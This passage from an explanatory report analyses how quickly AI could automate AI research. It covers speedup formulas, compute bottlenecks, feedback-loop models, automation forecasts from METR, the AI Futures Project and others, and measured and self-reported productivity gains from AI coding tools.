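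This only happens if AI's part takes almost no time. If AI is ten times as fast as people (k = 10), raising the automated share of the work from 90 to 99 per cent increases the overall speedup from 5.3 to 9.2 times, and full automation increases it only to 10. Time that people spend instructing agents and checking their work also lowers k. In the earlier example of a ten-day project, instructing and checking took a quarter of the old time, so k was 4.

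The formula doesn't show how long each step takes. The last few tasks may be the hardest to automate, in which case going from 90 to 99 per cent could take longer than going from 80 to 90.

### When researchers can change the mix of work

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. In practice, a researcher who can get code almost for free might try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which says how easily one input can replace another. A production function that keeps σ constant is called a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". If researchers can move their time freely between tasks, it gives

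speed = ((1 − s) + s × k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Here s is the share of researchers' time that the automated tasks used to take. When σ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, the formula is undefined, but its limit is k^s.

Suppose AI does half the work ten times as fast. The project then goes 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0, 3.2 times if σ is 1, and 5.5 times if σ is 2. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. The remaining human work then limits the speedup however fast AI becomes, although the limit is higher than in Amdahl's law (4 times instead of 2 when σ is 0.5). When σ is 1 or more, the speedup has no limit, because researchers can do more and more of the tasks that AI speeds up.

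Forecasters mostly assume low values for tasks within AI research. Kwa uses 0 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and describes a more complicated model by the AI Futures Project whose setting is equivalent to one third. Kwa's simplest estimate of uplift from Anthropic's code output used 1. All three values are assumptions, not measurements, and the choice of value matters most when AI is very fast at some tasks and no help with others.

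### Computing power as a limit

Researchers can move their time from one task to another within a day, but a lab can't turn spare working hours into computer chips. Economists therefore treat compute as a separate input:

effort = (γ × compute^r + (1 − γ) × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Labour includes work by both people and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases but compute doesn't, with γ = 0.45.

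| σ between labour and compute | Ten times the labour | A hundred times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 5.1 | 41 | no limit |

When σ is 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's rule of thumb, under which making researchers 3.5 times as productive doubles the pace of algorithmic research. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour applies to making the same researchers faster. In Kwa's METR model, AI is instead equivalent to extra researchers, who help less because they duplicate one another's work and still have to wait for results. The exponent on labour in that model is roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so ten times as many researchers would make research only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast.

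Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from labs' hiring and compute use. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and labs respond by using much more compute per employee, the two are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

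Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute. Their second estimate, which counted experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute, was −0.10. Such experiments need more compute as the largest models grow. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive.

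The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed the same from year to year, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed.

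The value of σ determines whether AI could make algorithms improve explosively without more chips. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops rising, however many AI researchers a lab runs. Explosive growth would then require each improvement to make later ones so much easier to find that human researchers would have been enough to start it, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, explosive growth is possible as long as the extra AI researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

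Labs keep getting more chips, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock grows about 3.3-fold a year. When σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to research compute, so a shortage of compute would keep research from getting far ahead of chip supply but would not stop it. If labs need experiments near the scale of their largest models, those experiments will get larger as the models do and use up much of the added compute.

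### Time lags and gradual automation

*How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough note by the research group Forethought, distinguishes how long the change to AI-driven progress takes from how much faster progress is afterwards. It argues that two things make a very sudden change unlikely.

The pace of automation depends partly on the delay before one improvement can help with the next. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though post-training takes much less. Better chip designs take many months to reach production, and new chip factories take years to build. The pace also depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks, which it does one at a time, and more slowly where the tasks are varied, take a long time, or have to be done in the physical world, where data is scarce.

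On both counts, software research could change faster than chip design, and chip design faster than chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, its tasks are less varied, and the labs employ the experts whose work the models need to learn from. In 2025 Forethought estimated that only a few hundred people in the leading labs did this research. AI could raise that to the equivalent of millions, and Forethought cites estimates of the resulting speed-up that range from 2 to 20 times.

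These delays make a change within weeks unlikely but still allow one within a year. A lab that trains a new model every three months can repeat the cycle four times a year, or more often if post-training improvements are enough. When the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, added training time to its forecasting model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely and takeoff became somewhat slower overall. The number of tasks that AI takes over at once therefore probably matters more than the delays. Forethought also points out that rapid progress in software could make the later changes in chip design and production very sudden.

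### When progress sustains itself

AI can speed up its own development without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of AI capabilities keeps rising even when a lab gets no more researchers or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, which helps the models find even better algorithms, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

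The economists express the strength of the loop as three numbers multiplied together: how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much more capable better algorithms make them. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The economists estimate the numbers as follows:

- **Effort to algorithms.** Labs' research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. This gives a value of 1.
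- **Algorithms to capability.** Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- **Capability to effort.** To triple efficiency again in the same time, a lab needs three times the research effort. If it gets no more people or chips, the 7 extra points have to supply all of it, which takes about 15 per cent more research productivity per point.

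Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the economists estimate that AI has actually raised research effort by about 9 per cent per point since coding agents launched. At that rate, a seven-point increase less than doubles research effort. The loop's strength is therefore about 0.6, which is too weak for it to sustain itself.

A loop below 1 can still speed up research a great deal without ever making progress self-sustaining. If people and compute keep growing at a steady rate, the same equations imply that a loop of strength x eventually makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − x) times as fast as they would without it, which is 2.5 times at 0.6 and 10 times at 0.9. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics, and adds that the loop can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

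The estimate of 0.6 is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to 10-fold for all of a lab's methods together. At 10-fold, with the other numbers unchanged, the gain needed per point would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may recently have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the gain needed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The economists also think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

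Such an acceleration could also be short. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of running a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Efficiency might rise quickly at first, but it can at most double, because the other half of the cost remains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that none of the reasons to expect the acceleration to fade has overwhelming evidence, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

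### Adding the rest of the economy

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself through software alone can become self-sustaining when combined with other loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, such as software and chips, in which discoveries in one sector help research in the others. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

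For example, suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips makes research in that field 0.6 per cent more productive and research in the other 0.5 per cent more productive. If only software improved, its growth would slow, because each 1 per cent improvement has to raise the output of research by at least 1 per cent to sustain growth. But if both improve by 1 per cent, research in each becomes 1.1 per cent more productive, and growth speeds up. With more sectors, the economists put these effects in a matrix and check whether its largest eigenvalue, a measure of their combined strength, is above 1.

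In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite. No real economy could reach that point, so the result implies that growth would become very fast before something outside the model stopped it. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as AI took over tasks quickly enough. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it doesn't predict when labs will achieve this.

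The economic loop already operates for a single lab, since better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. It is slower than the software loop because building chips takes time.

### Whether research is the main driver

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that the usual account overestimates how much of AI's value will come from research. American output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Epoch AI attributes only about a fifth of that growth to R&D, and the rest to investment in equipment, better management, learning on the job and other causes. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour, so companies with AI that could do any job would earn most of their money outside research.

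Epoch AI also doubts that research will be among the first jobs AI can do completely. It listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others included handling tissue samples, using equipment and directing studies. Epoch AI reasons that by the time AI could do all of this, it could also do most ordinary jobs.

Epoch AI thinks that a shortage of compute would probably stop a loop based on software alone. It offers two pieces of indirect evidence. First, of the fields it examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, which suggests that experiments matter. Second, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, efficiency would improve less than tenfold before the loop stopped, because even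 unlimited labour would raise research effort only 6.4-fold (third column of figures in the table above).

The first argument is about where AI creates the most economic value, not how fast labs can automate their own work. Even if research is a small part of the economy, it largely determines how fast algorithms improve. The second argument is weaker for AI research than for medicine, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, so AI research could accelerate while most of the economy changes little. Survey results so far are consistent with this. Nine in ten executives report that AI has had no effect on their firms' productivity, while agents already do much of the coding at AI labs. However, Epoch AI's claim is about full automation, which neither the labs nor the wider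 economy has reached.

The argument about compute is the strongest of the three, but it depends on a comparison with factories. Epoch AI says there is no good estimate for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu later estimated values both above and below 0.7. Davidson and colleagues' result also suggests that broad automation and automated research would reinforce each other, so a little broad automation could make automated research much more powerful.

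### How long the handover takes in two forecasting models

Kwa's model and a simple version of the AI Futures Project's turn out to use nearly the same curve. Kwa assumes that the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how readily better models lead to more automation. Once AI can do more than half, each further gain in capability automates a roughly constant fraction of what remains. Kwa also assumes that AI's part takes no time, so researcher uplift is 1/(1 − f). Uplift minus 1 is therefore f/(1 − f), which grows exponentially if effective compute does.

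The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be good enough to replace human programmers. It estimates how many times faster AI makes coding today, which it calls the uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, and the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a fixed rate. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, estimated that the uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that replacing human programmers would take an uplift of 20.

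If AI's part takes no time, an uplift of 2 means AI does half of the work, and an uplift of 20 means it does 95 per cent. Going from half to 95 per cent requires uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4¼ doublings. This gives a direct estimate of how gradual the handover would be.

| Assumption | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Time from 50% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys at Anthropic, adjusted by the AI Futures Project | 3½ months | 1.2 years |
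| Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | 1.8 years |
| METR model, fastest automation | 5 months | 1.7 years |
| METR model, slowest automation | 14 months | 4.8 years |

The METR rows use Kwa's growth rates for January 2026, when algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold. Three of the four results fall between one and three years, which is between abrupt and gradual, and the fourth is gradual. The handover would be abrupt if the doubling time were under three months and gradual if it were over eight and a half months.

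The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result. The AI Futures Project's figures are for coding only, and the rest of research may take longer. Effective compute could grow faster as AI speeds up research, which would shorten the interval, or more slowly if the supply of chips and researchers levels off, as Kwa assumes it will after 2029. Both models also produce smooth curves by design, so they can't show a sudden jump, which might happen if one new AI model made most checking unnecessary.

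### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts of when AI will do all of AI R&D range from 2027 to the early 2030s, partly because forecasters define full automation differently. In February 2026, Kwa's median forecast was that AI would do more than 99 per cent of AI R&D in 2032. Kwa made several assumptions that delay this date. Kwa assumed that AI never takes over every task, that it doesn't develop better research judgement than people, and that abundant automated work cannot make up for a shortage of human work. Kwa also assumed that the number of researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10 per cent a year, and that growth in compute also slows from 2029.

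Even so, research output in the model is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The date depends mainly on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how readily better AI models lead to automation. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses, but expects any reasonable model to give a date before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI R&D without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. Clark's *Automating AI Research* defines this as a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He based the forecast on the trend across many public tests of the relevant skills. For example, the best score on CORE-Bench, which asks AI to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, rose from about 21 to 95 per cent in 15 months.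 In another test, AI had to fine-tune small models to do better on benchmarks. The best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, while versions made by human experts scored 51 per cent.

Clark doesn't think AI can come up with radical new ideas yet, but argues that it may not need to. He thinks most progress comes from making a system bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which is engineering that AI does well. The tests are better evidence that AI can automate engineering than that it can automate research as a whole, and Clark says it is unclear how much of research it can automate. The tests also have clear scores, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding what is worth measuring.

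*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November, is the most recent forecast and predicts the earliest date. All of the project's forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A lab could reach that point and still employ people, if people and AI together did better than AI alone.

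Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly thanks to AI. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on one measurement, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that others also moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's findings, while many sceptics remained.

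### How earlier forecasts have fared

The forecast with the best-documented record is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, a figure later revised to 75 per cent. By November, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. The two results are compatible because the earlier grade combined many measures, including benchmark scores and companies' resources, while the later estimate covered only how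 much AI speeds up its own development.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August he gave a 50 per cent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029. Three months later he thought it would likely arrive in 2027.

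These large shifts come partly from how the models work. Kwa found that in an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption, whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The group has since added estimates based on coding uplift and on AI companies' revenue. In August all three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried to do so without looking at the results first, but Lifland saw some results before setting his numbers for uplift.

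Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that by early March, its author's mid-January forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too low. The author's forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year also seemed wrong at first, but the result was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

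Predictions of test scores are easier to check than predictions of how much of a lab's work AI will do. Kwa wanted to test his model against earlier years but thought this was probably not feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

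## Controlled tests and researchers' own estimates of their speedup

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to let them use it for some tasks and not for others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a test of this kind with 16 programmers, run between February and June 2025, when coding agents were new.

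### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The programmers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had contributed for five years on average, to projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

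Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39 per cent and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38 per cent.

Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, but they mostly used artificial exercises or counted output, such as lines of code, which AI can increase without more work getting done. Here the programmers defined each task before the coin toss, so extra code could not make AI look better.

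Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have of a project, and it slowed the programmers down more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or to people working on unfamiliar code.

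### Why the follow-up trial became unreliable

A second trial began in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and many now used agents such as Claude Code. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 per cent less. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference or slowed the programmers down by up to 9 per cent. METR (2026) published these figures in February and said they were an unreliable guide to the true speedup, which was probably larger.

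The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

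Keeping a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, three of them take one hour each and the other seven take nine, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34 per cent. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the other seven go from 70 hours to 63, and the measured saving is only 10 per cent.

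Agents also made it hard to record how long a task took, because programmers could turn to another task while an agent worked on the first. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The trial probably missed the heaviest users of AI, who are also most like the staff of an AI lab.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids most of these problems. Every participant tried to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave each one either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

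That figure is Fable 5's speedup over Opus 4.6, on top of any speedup Opus 4.6 provides over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as they were without AI. But the pilot covered only one task, with an unusually clear measure of success, so it provides little evidence about how much Fable 5 helps people decide what to work on.

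### How long a task AI can complete

METR also measures what AI can do alone. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds on half of its attempts, where length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a stricter version that requires an 80 per cent success rate.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. Skilled people do the tasks while METR times them, and each model then attempts every task about eight times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

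chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its ordinary four-hour horizon.

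*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

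A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by ten. At the newer rate, the horizon would go from one working day (8 hours) to one working month (160 hours) in about 16 months, instead of 30 at the older rate. A lab would still have to check the model's work on month-long projects, because the model would fail at half of them.

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. In early 2026 METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test had few long tasks, and the model could already do most of the tasks in it. The human times were uncertain too. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times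 for the rest.

A reanalysis from late November suggests that these errors matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the calculation. A consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change the slope. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

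Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

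This matters for judging whether progress is gradual or abrupt, because a horizon can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024 and tasks of about an hour and a half a year later. Much of that 22-fold rise was in the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Above half an hour, Fithian found a fairly regular relationship between length and difficulty, so the eightfold rise to 12 hours over the following year is probably a better guide to the pace of progress.

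### What well-specified tasks leave out

Most tasks behind these figures come with clear instructions and a way to score the result. Labs can train models on such work by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so models tend to be best at what is easiest to test. Kinniment and colleagues report that on coding and optimisation, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

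METR included some of these harder-to-score tasks in its November update. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

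Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) said in January that they were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. AI research needs very little of either skill, so these gaps matter less to a lab than the gap in judgement.

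Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met about 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none reached the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Work that meets two thirds of the requirements can still save time if finding and fixing the problems takes less time than starting from scratch.

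*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is far larger than this. Naam finds that, at 80 per cent reliability, benchmark trends imply that models can complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's records of real work do. The size of the gap is doubtful, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a different index rather than from METR's measurements, and because some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Still, a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do half of what a researcher does in 27 hours.

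### Anthropic's tests of research skills

Anthropic has tried to test some research skills individually. Whenever it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible, with results that still pass the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

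The test is good evidence that AI can now speed up code by repeatedly changing and timing it, with better results than people get in a working day. Labs do a lot of this kind of work. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns that real training would not speed up nearly as much. Its engineers have presumably already removed the obvious waste from their main training code.

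A second test concerns judgement. Anthropic reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers and Claude had investigated an open question together, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to each of these moments, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

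Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher at 51 per cent of the 129 moments, and Mythos Preview did so at 64 per cent in April 2026. Chance alone could move either figure by about eight points. More importantly, Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher's next move was poor. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

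These two results together give a rough idea of how far the models still had to go. If the 20 per cent applies to Mythos Preview, and researchers take a wrong turn in a share p of their decisions, the model wins

0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

of the time. That is more than half only if p is above 0.68, so the researchers would have to go wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. A researcher who knew when to take the model's advice could still gain a lot from it, but people rarely know at the time that they are taking a wrong turn. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that the models' judgement is improving than that it has caught up.

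The most ambitious of the tests was a whole project. Anthropic asked a group of agents whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found with one another. Their score was the share of a gap that they closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute.

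The agents had about ten times as many hours as the two people, assuming the people worked ordinary weeks, so the comparison was uneven. The result still shows how a lab can get around a shortage of researchers, since the agents' 800 hours cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and the research aimed to find one that would. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and having a score lets agents try idea after idea until one works. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues asked to write research papers had no such score, and both papers failed.

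### How much faster researchers think they are

None of these tests measures how much AI speeds up a lab's staff in their ordinary work. To estimate that, labs have mostly asked the staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Between February and April, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The table puts these answers on the same scale as the trial results.

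| Source | People | Speed or output, as a multiple of that without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025, measured | 16 programmers | 0.84 |
| First trial, what they believed | The same 16 | 1.25 |
| Second trial, from August 2025, measured | 10 returning programmers | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.6) |
| Second trial, measured | 47 new programmers | 1.04 (0.9 to 1.2) |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 |
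| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 130 research staff | 4 |

Better models probably explain part of the difference between the trials and the surveys, and the second trial left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most. But people also overestimate their speedup. In the first trial, participants thought they were about one and a half times as fast as they were. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, the fourfold gain they reported would actually be about 2.7-fold, close to the 2.5 that Kwa inferred from the company's code output. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, though, and Anthropic says only that the true figure was probably somewhat lower than four.

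The programmers in the first trial predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time, but they misjudged the effect of AI. To judge that effect, people have to imagine how long a task would have taken by hand, which gets harder the longer they have gone without doing any tasks that way.

Speed can also rise much more than the value of the work. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. AI doesn't change the other 36 hours. The academic has done 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, and can honestly report being 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and the research has hardly sped up.

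METR asked about value in three ways. In one, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2, well below the threefold gain in speed. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count work they would not otherwise have done. To prevent this, the March poll was limited to the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on anyway, but respondents may have counted other work too.

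Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own employees, who know the results of the trials, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

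Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. In the forecasting models of Kwa and the AI Futures Project, the key quantity is uplift minus 1. Based on the respondents' answers, it more than tripled in the first year, from 0.3 to 1, but would grow by only half in the second. If growth were that slow, labs would automate their research very gradually. The forecast is weak evidence, because people have so far tended to underestimate AI progress and METR recruited most of its respondents from outside the leading labs.

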